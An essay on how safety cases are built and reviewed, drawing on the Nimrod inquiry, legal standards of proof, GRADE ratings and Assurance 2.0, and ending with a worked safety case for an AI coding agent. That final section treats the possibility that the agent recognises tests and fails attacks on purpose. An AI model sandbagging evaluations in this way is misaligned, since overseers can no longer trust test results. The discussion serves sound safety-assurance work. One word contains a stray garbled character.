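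The question could also have been reopened in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Using the safety case to follow up such an incident would have been awkward, because the full case could be accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

Haddon-Cave held named individuals at all three organisations primarily responsible. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, whose logistics branch had a target of reducing its costs by 20% in five years. That pressure helps to explain why a junior official was managing the task, but an auditor who looks only at the signatures would miss it.

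### What Haddon-Cave criticised and recommended

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, often because a contractor wanted to justify its invoice, and they gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Project teams routinely outsourced them to consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft. For old aircraft, the consultants worked from decades-old design documents and ignored wear. They also set out to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

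Audits rarely caught any of this, because auditors examined the process rather than the substance. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He said that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Anyone who audits a sign-off from its records alone could make the same mistake.

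Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them "invaluable". He recommended that the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life and backed by a single risk register.

He also proposed the name "risk case", to remind people that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He defined it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". ALARP is the same legal duty that applies to reactors. The word "confirmation" is a poor choice, because an author asked to confirm something still knows which answer to look for.

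The ministry kept the name "safety case". Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, whereas the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues propose for AI would accompany a safety case and argue against it. Other recommendations have had more effect. Under the current manual, the person accountable for operating the aircraft owns its safety case and reports on it every year. That person must also arrange an independent check by someone free of undue commercial, peer or rank pressure, although the Military Aviation Authority does not prescribe how.

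### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, thinks the method itself is partly to blame. She argues this in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached, first among the problems she identifies. The author of a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe and gathers support for it. The regulator then reads an entirely one-sided argument, and may adopt the author's way of thinking instead of opposing it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

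The Nimrod example only partly supports Leveson's argument about confirmation bias. The safety case cited in-service data for a leak rate that the data contradicted, which looks like confirmation bias. But it also left 40% of the hazards open, and an author bent on proving the aircraft safe would have found some reason to close them. Haddon-Cave described that part of the work as rushed and badly managed, problems that could arise under any method.

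Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, questioned whether safety cases are especially prone to the bias. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, he asked why, if the bias is such a problem, it does not affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs without safety cases. In another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he wrote that assessors seemed to him to work the same way under both systems, and that some companies submitted the same arguments for the same equipment to both. This is one expert's experience, and he would see the same thing if both systems were equally biased.

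A better reply to Leveson is to give a reviewer the job of showing that the system is unsafe. A reviewer who is asked whether the Nimrod's leak rate is supported will find a citation to in-service data and may stop there. If asked instead to show how fuel could reach the hot pipe, the same person has to look for leaks, overflows and gaps in the insulation, and is much more likely to open the maintenance records. ONR gives its inspectors a similar rule, "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at York whose work Haddon-Cave endorsed, argued that the method needs people who are good at challenging a case, often at the regulator, as much as people who are good at writing one, and that the skills to challenge a case are too often missing. The reviewer can also write up the objections as a counter-case, a technique that has since been used in reviews of AI safety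 cases.

This only works if the reviewer has the time, access and standing to object. QinetiQ was the independent adviser in title but did not read the reports. A determined critic will also find something wrong with any system, so the person who signs still has to decide which objections matter.

The argument has already spread to AI. Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a safety case properly involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Their answer is persuasive if engineers begin the case early, but much less so if a company writes it in the weeks before a release.

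### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. They reject other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They concede that there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve, and much of the criticism of safety cases, particularly over cost, is anecdotal too.

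The available studies mostly describe how people use the method. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports the opinions of safety experts, many of whom have a professional stake in the method. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, by Sujan, Habli and colleagues, compared practice across several industries and called for more research on effectiveness and cost. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* evaluated a programme from 2011 to 2016 in which nine British hospitals tried using safety cases for patient care. It was a case study, which suits finding out how staff coped with the method but not measuring how many patients it saved from harm.

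A direct test would be difficult because major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry averages one every ten years and then adopts safety cases. Even if they make no difference, there is about a 41% chance of one accident or none in the next 20 years, which would look like an improvement on the expected two. The industry will probably also have changed its equipment, training and regulation in that time.

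The Nimrod can't settle the question either. Its design flaws were introduced between 1969 and 1989, long before it had a safety case, and according to Haddon-Cave, a competent safety case would have exposed them. It would be more practical to count the serious hazards that engineers find while preparing safety cases and then remove. There should be many more of these than accidents, and researchers could compare the count with the number that other methods of analysis find on the same equipment.

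## Courts and medical panels: proof without a formula

Courts reach verdicts from testimony, documents and physical traces, but nobody knows an exact method for combining them. Someone reviewing a safety case for an AI model has much the same problem. Legal scholars have argued for more than fifty years about whether probability theory could provide such a method. Medical panels that write treatment guidelines have been more practical. They still rely on judgement, but their reviewers must set it out in a standard form and publish their reasons.

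### Three standards and the cost of error

A claimant in a civil case must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in America, the preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American courts also use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for serious civil decisions such as confining someone to a hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of O. J. Simpson. A jury acquitted him of murder in 1995, but the victim's family later won a civil suit over the same killing.

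Judges generally refuse to put numbers on these standards. Scholars who do so usually set the civil standard at a probability above 0.5, clear and convincing evidence at about 0.75 to 0.8, and the criminal standard at 0.9 or 0.95.

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan explained where such numbers could come from. A criminal court can make two mistakes, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one, and it should choose the verdict with the lower expected cost. Suppose that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If the probability of guilt is *p*, convicting has an expected cost of 9 × (1 − *p*), and acquitting has an expected cost of 1 × *p*. The court should convict when

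*p* > 9(1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.9.

At *p* = 0.8, for example, the expected harm is 1.8 from convicting and only 0.8 from acquitting, so the court should acquit. For any ratio *k* between the two harms, the threshold is *k* / (*k* + 1). In a civil case, making the wrong defendant pay is about as bad as leaving a deserving claimant unpaid, so the ratio is 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

A threshold of 0.9 does not mean that courts will acquit nine guilty people for every innocent person they convict. If every defendant were 95% likely to be guilty, the courts would convict them all, so five convictions in a hundred would be wrong and no guilty person would be acquitted.

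Kaplan's reasoning also implies that the standard should vary from case to case, since a wrongful murder conviction does more harm than a wrongful conviction for shoplifting. But the law applies one standard to all crimes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, one argument for this is that defendants have a right to equal concern, and a lower standard for some would expose them to a greater risk of wrongful conviction. Safety engineers, by contrast, openly demand more rigour as criticality rises.

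Another objection is that the consequences of error are reasons for acting, not for believing, so they cannot help a court decide what happened. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen answered this by distinguishing believing a claim from accepting it, which means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context. A judge can accept a fact in a civil case and decline to accept it in a criminal one, on the same evidence and with the same private belief. A sign-off is also an acceptance in Cohen's sense, because it covers one action and the signatory may still have doubts.

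### Two puzzles about probability

Many scholars deny that the legal standards are simply probabilities, and Cohen supplied two of their best-known arguments. In the gatecrasher paradox, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organiser, who issued no tickets and has no witness to who paid, sues one spectator picked at random. The probability that this person did not pay is 0.501, which is above the civil threshold. Yet most people think the organiser should lose. The same evidence would work against every spectator, so the organiser could collect from all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

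A higher probability doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 25 prisoners are in a yard, 24 of them kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one refused to join in. If a prosecutor charges one of the 25 at random, the probability that the accused is guilty is 0.96. Scholars widely agree that the court must acquit.

One explanation is that the evidence would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. A witness who says she saw him climb the fence is different, because she probably would not have said so if he had come in through the gate. Another explanation is that spectators would gain nothing by paying if the attendance figures were enough to make any of them liable. A few scholars reply that the intuition is a prejudice. If witnesses are right 70% of the time and a statistic is right 90% of the time, a court that insists on witnesses will make more mistakes.

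The other puzzle, the conjunction problem, arises because most legal claims have several elements. In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose that, on the evidence, each element has a probability of 0.7. Both are above 0.5, so the claimant seems to have proved the case. But if the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the claim as a whole is more likely false than true.

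The court could apply the threshold to the whole claim instead, but the difficulty of proving a case would then depend on how many parts the law divides it into. On a simplified definition, murder has two elements (causing a death and intending to) and theft has four. To reach 0.95 overall, a prosecutor would have to prove each element of murder to about 0.975 and each element of theft to about 0.987, even though murder is the more serious crime. The joint probability also depends on how the elements are related. In the negligence case, it can range from 0.4 if the two elements tend to exclude each other to 0.7 if they tend to be true together. Engineering arguments raise the same problem on a larger scale because they may have dozens of supporting claims.

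### Rival accounts of proof

Bayesians, who want courts to update the odds of guilt with likelihood ratios, have replies to both puzzles. If a claimant brings only a statistic, the absence of other evidence is suspicious, and the court should lower its estimate. This reply works when an organiser could have called the gate staff as witnesses, but not in the prison case, where better evidence doesn't exist. To solve the conjunction problem, Bayesians can assess the whole claim against all the evidence.

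Their main difficulty is finding the numbers. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of one million. If the court starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the defendant is guilty, it ends at 99.9%. If it starts at 1 in a million, it ends at about 50%. The presumption of innocence requires a low starting point, but nobody can say how low, and starting at zero would make conviction impossible. Likelihood ratios are also uncertain because they depend on the comparison group. When Michael Pizarro was tried for murder in California, an FBI analyst testified that about one unrelated Hispanic person in 250,000 would share his genetic profile. The appeal court objected in 2003 that nobody knew whether the killer was Hispanic.

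Psychologists have found that jurors don't multiply odds anyway. They arrange the evidence into a story, and as they lean towards a verdict they reinterpret evidence they have already heard. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo built their account, relative plausibility, on the idea that courts compare explanations. Each standard then becomes a comparison between the stories that the two sides tell:

| Standard | As a probability | As a comparison of explanations |
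|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Above 0.5 | The best available explanation includes every element of the claim |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 0.75 to 0.8 | That explanation is substantially better than its rivals |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 0.9 to 0.95 | There is a plausible explanation of guilt and none of innocence |

*Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (Pardo and Allen, 2018) defends relative plausibility as the best overall account of legal proof. It fits the gatecrasher case well, because the organiser has no story about this spectator that explains the evidence better than his having paid. It also seems to avoid the conjunction problem, since the court compares whole stories without multiplying the probabilities of their parts. But Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, argue that the problem remains.

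Critics also complain that "plausible" is vague, and that the better of two explanations may still be a poor one. Comparing whole stories can also hide prejudice. A juror who finds a story convincing partly because of the defendant's race may never notice, but might if asked to say how much each fact counted. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, tends to agree with Allen and Pardo's conclusion, but points out that they mean it as an empirical claim and present no data for it. The dispute with the Bayesians may also be narrower than it looks, since Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, accepts relative plausibility as a description of what courts do and finds it consistent with Bayesian reasoning.

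Both accounts tend to neglect what the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921 called the "weight" of a conclusion, meaning the amount of evidence it rests on. He observed that new evidence may raise or lower a conclusion's probability but always increases its weight. The 0.501 in the gatecrasher case rests on almost no evidence. If ten witnesses had testified and the court still put the probability at 0.501, the weight would be much greater.

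Cohen turned weight into a standard of proof by counting the challenges a claim has survived. Suppose the police find a man near a burgled house at night with a stolen watch. Such a person is normally the burglar, but the defence produces evidence that he picked the watch up in the street. The prosecution answers with evidence that it could not have been lying there. On Cohen's account, guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt when the prosecution's case has survived every such challenge. The weakness is that challenges are seldom answered conclusively. A court may be only fairly sure that the watch was never in the street, and it then has to judge how much doubt is left, which is the problem Cohen wanted to avoid.

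The legal scholar Dale Nance treats the weight of evidence as something for judges to manage. If a party could have produced important evidence and didn't, the judge can decide that point against that party, which gives both sides a reason to bring complete evidence. A safety regulator can create a similar incentive by refusing permission until the developer runs an obvious test that is missing.

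### What an appeal can check

None of these accounts gives a court a procedure that a second court could repeat to get the same answer. Appeal courts instead look for mistakes in the material that led to the verdict.

In 1964 Janet and Malcolm Collins stood trial for a robbery in Los Angeles. Witnesses had described an interracial couple in a yellow car, a man with a beard and moustache and a woman with a blond ponytail. The prosecutor gave a mathematician a probability for each feature, from 1 in 3 for a blond woman to 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. The mathematician multiplied them to get 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict in 1968. Men with beards often have moustaches, so the features were not independent, and the individual figures had no reliable source.

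Even if the figure had been correct, it would not have been the probability that the couple were innocent. If the Collinses were initially one of six million couples equally likely to be guilty, matching a description that fits one innocent couple in 12 million would raise the probability of their guilt to only about two in three.

The jurors had given no reasons, so nobody could know how much the calculation influenced them. The court could still find the error because the prosecutor's figures were in the trial record. Judges who sit without a jury leave more to examine. In American federal civil trials, they must state their findings of fact separately from their conclusions of law. Suppose a judge writes that she rejected a driver's account because his phone records showed a call at the moment of the crash. An appeal court can check the phone records, but it will rarely overrule her on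 which witnesses seemed honest, because it did not see them testify. Her verdict is still holistic, but someone else can check parts of it.

An appeal court can weigh only the evidence put before it. A British jury convicted Sally Clark in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had put the chance of a cot death in such a family at 1 in 8,543 and squared it, giving 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring the figure ignored genetic or environmental causes that the brothers may have shared. The Court of Appeal knew of this criticism in 2000 but upheld the conviction. It quashed the conviction only in 2003, after it emerged that a prosecution pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results from the second baby, which the judges in 2000 had not known about.

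### GRADE: ratings with published reasons

Medical researchers have gone further than courts in standardising how they record a judgement. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty here means how confident one can be that the estimated effect of a treatment is close to the true one, so the evidence for a tiny benefit can have higher certainty than the evidence for a huge one.

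Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating, and each has a fairly close equivalent in AI safety:

| Reason to lower the rating | In medicine | A comparable fault in an AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they had | The test machine had no network connection |
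| Inconsistency | Trials gave conflicting results | Two red teams reached opposite conclusions |
| Indirectness | Trials measured a substitute for the outcome that matters | Biology questions stood in for making a weapon |
| Imprecision | Trials had too few patients | Testers made only fifty attempts |
| Publication bias | Researchers did not publish unfavourable trials | The developer left out tests that went badly |

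Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for non-randomised studies, if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

*Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) is part of the handbook of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. It requires reviewers to justify and document every rating, and advises them to consider explaining a decision to leave a rating unchanged if others might question it. Reviewers publish the results in a table with footnotes.

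One of the handbook's sample tables covers compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in the deep veins is rated high. The evidence on clots near the skin is rated moderate, because the results are also compatible with a small increase in risk. The evidence on swelling is rated low, because nobody had validated the measurement and the people measuring knew who had worn stockings. A reader who thinks blinding hardly matters for swelling can see which judgement to dispute.

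Publishing the reasons also lets readers with no medical knowledge find plain mistakes. A footnote to the stockings table gives the assumed risk for high-risk travellers as 30 per 1,000, but the table has 20. The same row puts the risk with stockings at 8 per 1,000 at most. Multiplying the upper estimate of relative risk, 0.26, by 30 gives 7.8, which rounds to 8, while multiplying it by 20 gives 5.2. So the reviewers seem to have calculated with 30, and the 20 is probably a slip.

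The rating can depend on the threshold reviewers set for an effect that matters. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified version of the system, uses trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia as an example. The drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 6 to 52. If the smallest benefit worth having is 5 deaths prevented per 1,000, the whole range is above the threshold and the rating stays the same, but if it is 10, part of the range is below the threshold and the rating drops. Reviewers who set the threshold after seeing the results could择 the rating too, so Guyatt and colleagues have them set it first.

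### How far raters agree

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) found that raters agreed more when they used GRADE than when they relied on intuition. This would not be expected if GRADE only gave people a tidier way to write down their opinions. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE each rated the evidence for 16 medical outcomes by intuition and then with GRADE. For two raters, reliability (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the developers. The developers' intuitive ratings agreed no better than the students', which suggests that expertise alone does not make holistic judgements consistent.

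The study probably makes GRADE look somewhat more reliable than it is. Everyone had completed two training exercises, several of the researchers had helped create GRADE, and the raters used it on their second look at each outcome. Reliability did not improve when pairs of raters discussed their ratings and submitted a joint one.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had less encouraging results when they applied GRADE to three of their own reviews. Two experienced reviewers rated each one separately. The measure of agreement was kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in a review of treatments for infant bronchiolitis and 0.18 in a review of pain relief for hip fractures. In the third review, on shoulder injuries, one reviewer gave every item the same overall rating, which made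 kappa impossible to calculate. The two reviewers agreed 58% of the time.

Raters agreed least about imprecision, with a kappa of about 0.2 in all three reviews. They often had no accepted figure for how large a benefit had to be or how many patients were enough. They also disagreed about whether "very low" meant weak evidence or no evidence at all. Raters can settle such disagreements before anyone sees the results. Agreement also varied in a more recent paper, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, where one reviewer worked with three colleagues in turn and kappa was 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00.

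Guyatt (2025), one of GRADE's developers, acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that two decades of papers had left users with outdated and poorly organised guidance. A more serious criticism is that raters can choose a rating first and find reasons for it later. In a reply to a user's question on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, the adviser lists further reasons for lowering a rating that "would also get you to" very low certainty, "if that is your judgment of what is appropriate". Others can still challenge reasons found this way, but the reasons do not show how the rater reached the rating. Agreement between raters does not show that they are right either, since two people with the same training may make the same mistake.

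### What carries over to a safety sign-off

Kaplan's threshold works for safety cases if it is applied to confidence in the claim and not to the risk itself. Suppose a developer claims that a release carries a negligible chance of catastrophe, and that if the claim is false the chance is 5%. A catastrophe would cost £100 billion, so wrongly accepting the claim has an expected cost of £5 billion. Wrongly rejecting it would delay a useful product, at a cost of £50 million. Wrongly accepting is therefore 100 times as costly, so the signatory should be at least 99% confident before accepting. The inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets an auditor see whether someone judged a dangerous release by the standard of proof for a minor civil dispute.

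The gatecrasher paradox is a warning about arguments from track records. If 99% of past AI releases did no serious harm, that statistic would be the same whether or not the next model is dangerous. The statistic may help set the starting odds, but the developer also needs evidence that would probably have come out differently if this model were unsafe.

A safety reviewer could use relative plausibility to look for such evidence. Allen and Pardo's theory describes what courts do, but *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* (2019) considers it as a starting point for telling people how to assess evidence. The reviewer could write down the most plausible story in which the model is dangerous and the tests still came out as they did. For the fifty attacks from the disconnected machine, that story is that the test could not have worked.

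In court, the defence has every reason to look for a plausible explanation of innocence. The judge can remain fairly passive because each party searches for weaknesses in the other's case. An AI developer usually designs the tests, runs them and writes the safety argument, and often nobody has the job of opposing it. The test of "no plausible explanation of innocence" means little unless someone has searched hard for one, as a defence lawyer may do for months.

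Courts also judge events that have already happened, such as whether the defendant robbed a shop. A safety case predicts how a system will behave with users and attackers who may not yet have tried it, so a sign-off needs a scope and conditions for reopening it, which a verdict does not. Thin evidence is harder to excuse in a safety case, because a developer can run another test, while a court usually has to decide on whatever evidence the parties bring.

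GRADE's starting ratings would not transfer well to AI safety cases. No one can run a randomised trial of catastrophes, so almost all evidence about severe AI risks would start at "low" and then be marked down for indirectness. A scale that rates nearly every safety case "very low" would not help anyone choose between them. GRADE's format is more useful. Two reviewers could rate the evidence separately against a fixed list of faults before discussing it, and keep both sets of ratings on file.

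Medical panels also rate the evidence separately from deciding what to recommend. Low-certainty evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation rather than none, according to the summary in HIFA's *BMJ* (2025). An official could likewise approve a small, closely watched release on weak evidence, as long as the official still records the evidence as weak.

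## Assurance 2.0: recording why an argument is accepted

GRADE panels rate evidence in a standard form, but a safety case also has to connect many pieces of evidence to one claim. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, developed a method for this called Assurance 2.0. They introduced it in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), and *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) gives the fullest account. The person writing the safety case builds the argument from a few permitted kinds of step and records why each step should be believed, what doubts people raised, and how those doubts were handled. Outside reviewers have since applied the method to Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

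### Five kinds of step

In most safety cases, authors can connect claims however they like, so reviewers first have to work out what each step is for. Bloomfield and Rushby originally allowed only five kinds:

- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. "The brakes are good" might become "the car stops within 40 metres".
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each component or each hazard.
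- Substitution moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about something equivalent or closely related, such as from a design to the finished product.
- Calculation works out one value from others, as with the failure rate of two pumps.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) includes a sixth, which supports a claim by refuting its opposite.

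Each step should be deductive, which means that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. This usually takes an extra condition, known as a side-claim:

(side-claim and smaller claims) → larger claim.

Suppose an engineer splits "the aircraft is safe from fire" into one claim for each way a fire could start. The conclusion follows only if the list is complete, so the side-claim is that nothing has been left out. This needs its own evidence, such as a record that a competent team used a recognised hazard analysis method. The Nimrod's safety case left out fuel from the overflow valve. With a side-claim, someone would have had to state that the list was complete, and a reviewer could have asked how they knew, although the side-claim itself would not have identified the missing fuel source.

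Bloomfield and Rushby prefer deductive steps because when the evidence only suggests the conclusion, the step leaves a doubt unstated. Even with deduction, the conclusion is not certain, because the claims at the bottom of the argument still depend on evidence. A few steps may be non-deductive if the safety case's author marks them and treats the gap as a doubt.

### From something measured to something useful

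Evidence normally enters the argument in two steps. First, an evidence step supports a claim about "something measured", for example that a program passed certain tests. A substitution step then uses that claim to support one about "something useful", for example that the program contains no dangerous leftover code.

It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. In the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. Because they had counted only the aircraft that survived, the figures showed where an aircraft could be hit and still get home, not that the fuselage most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the parts with fewer holes, such as the engines.

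A safety case should justify the step from a measurement to a useful claim by citing a "theory", a self-contained account of what a kind of evidence shows and under what conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a father deciding whether his son's friend is a safe driver. The friend has a licence, no accidents, a good reputation and no upheaval in his life. It would be better to cite a theory of young men's driving, written by specialists, and show that it applies to this friend than to argue from scratch that these four facts are enough. Experts then need to examine the theory only once, and later reviewers check whether its conditions hold. Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines.

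### Indefeasibility and the three perspectives

An argument is good enough when it is indefeasible, meaning that "no credible doubts or new evidence could change the decision" (Stroud, 2026, *Assurance Cases*). Developers and reviewers can also use this criterion to decide when to stop work.

An argument can be indefeasible without being certain. Engineers may design a system to survive two sensor faults, knowing that three could happen at once. The argument can still be indefeasible if they have examined that possibility and are confident that it would not change the decision.

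Bloomfield and Rushby judge confidence in an argument from three perspectives. The positive perspective covers whether the argument is sound, meaning that every step follows and the evidence is strong enough for the claims it supports. The negative perspective is the search for reasons the argument might be wrong, and the third covers the residual doubts left after that search. They treat a numerical probability for the whole argument as optional and no longer recommend their earlier formulas for general use.

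### How much a test result adds

A claim may be very probable even though the evidence offered for it is worthless, because people believed it before they saw the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which show how much difference the evidence makes. One, from Keynes, compares the probability of the claim before and after the evidence. Another, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used for codebreaking, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

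log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ],

where *C* is the claim, *E* the evidence and P(*E* | *C*) the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. Taking the logarithm means that worthless evidence scores zero. Reviewers should apply the measure to the useful claim, because evidence nearly always supports the measured one.

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that writes software on the company's own servers. The company claims that the agent cannot break into a well-defended network. Its evidence is that the agent failed all fifty test attacks, this time from a machine with a working connection. An agent that cannot break in would produce this result 98% of the time, because there is a 2% chance that the scoring program records a false success.

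The other half of the ratio requires the company to imagine that it is wrong. Suppose an able agent would succeed in one attack in ten. It would then fail fifty in a row with probability 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005. But there may also be a 10% chance that the testers' prompts and tools were too poor to bring out its ability, and a 40% chance that an able agent would recognise the tests and fail on purpose. Adding these explanations one at a time gives:

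| Why an able agent might fail all fifty | P(*E* \| not *C*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 0.005 | 190 | 99.5% |
| Bad luck or poor testing | 0.105 | 9 | 90% |
| Bad luck, poor testing or failing on purpose | 0.463 | 2 | 68% |

Evaluation awareness changes only the denominator of the ratio, since an agent that can't break in fails whether or not it notices the test. Running 5,000 attacks instead of 50 would leave the ratio at about 2, because an agent that is holding back would fail those too.

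These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using any such figure as a rigid pass mark. They want reviewers to try different numbers and see what matters. Here the number of attacks matters much less than whether the agent was trying.

The same mathematics helps in choosing which evidence to look for next. A second result adds the most support when, given the first, it is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false. After an agent has failed at fifty attacks, another failure adds almost nothing, but it would add more if a copy of the agent trained on successful attacks also failed.

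### Defeaters

Anyone who examines the case can attach a doubt to any part of it, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Clarissa, the software that supports the method, then marks that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). This continues up to the top-level claim, so the case stays unfinished while any doubt is open.

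Investigators either dismiss the doubt or refine it into a specific defeater, such as "the list of hazards is incomplete". Showing that the defeater is false refutes it, though others may challenge the refutation. If the defeater is correct, it is "sustained", and the developers have to change the argument or the system. They may accept it as a residual doubt only if the risk is insignificant. Settled defeaters stay in the file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can read the answer.

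Clarissa treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater, so a step that nobody has read looks the same as one that three experts have examined and accepted. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports, and in Clarissa it would have left a file with no objections. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick each step they had checked, but preferred defeaters because these record the reason for an objection. An auditor would want both, with each tick showing who made it.

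### Residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining doubts into three types. Deductiveness doubts concern gaps in the reasoning, such as the third sensor fault. Evidential doubts concern weaknesses in a kind of evidence, such as a code-checking tool whose false alarms people have to dismiss by hand. Interior doubts arise when the justification for a step is unconvincing. If the step itself might be wrong, the developers have to investigate rather than accept the doubt as residual.

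The probability that the top-level claim is false is at most the sum of the three:

P(claim false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

If the doubts about a claim come to 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the claim has at most a 3.5% chance of being false, provided the developers have identified all the doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds contextual doubts, which concern whether assumptions about the system's surroundings will still hold after release. It suggests monitoring the system in use as one way to manage them.

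Each doubt also gets a grade based on its risk, which is its likelihood multiplied by the harm. A significant doubt is above the threshold of concern by itself, so the developers must remove or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts together may exceed it, so someone has to track their total risk. A doubt is negligible if all doubts of its kind together stay below the threshold.

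### The record of one AI argument

The company claims that its coding agent is safe to sell for six months as far as computer attacks are concerned. Its first argument rested on the agent's fifty failed attacks, but a reviewer objected that the agent might have failed on purpose. The likelihood ratio was only about 2, so the company could not refute this objection. The doubt was significant because a break-in could do great harm.

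The company therefore changed the system. The agent can now reach the internet only through a gateway, a short program that allows downloads from twenty listed sites and blocks everything else. An auditor would receive this record, in which the last two rows each combine a measurement with the useful claim drawn from it:

| Step | Justification | Defeater | How it was settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concretion: "safe" means that the agent itself will not break into a network | Company policy names this harm | A customer could break in by following the agent's advice | Sustained. A separate case now covers advice |
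| 2. Evidence: the agent failed all fifty attacks | Two engineers checked the logs | The test machine may have had no connection | Refuted. A human tester broke in from the same machine |
| 3. Substitution: the agent failed, so it is unable to break in | An able agent would have succeeded at least once | The agent may have failed on purpose | Sustained. The company withdrew steps 2 and 3 and built the gateway |
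| 4. Decomposition: the gateway blocks attacks, and the servers have no other connection | Side-claim: all traffic goes either through the gateway or round it | The agent could attack one of the twenty sites | Sustained. The gateway now allows only plain download requests |
| 5. Evidence: the gateway allows nothing else | Analysts checked all 300 lines of the program | The company may have installed a different version | Refuted. The installed copy matches the one checked |
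| 6. Evidence: the servers have no other connection | An engineer inspected the cables and scanned the network | Someone could add a connection later | Accepted as residual doubt A |

| Residual doubt | Grade | Reason for accepting it | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Someone could add a connection to the servers | Minor | An hourly scan would reveal it | Head of infrastructure |
| B. A plain download request might exploit a flaw in a listed site | Minor | The sites already receive such requests from strangers | Head of security |
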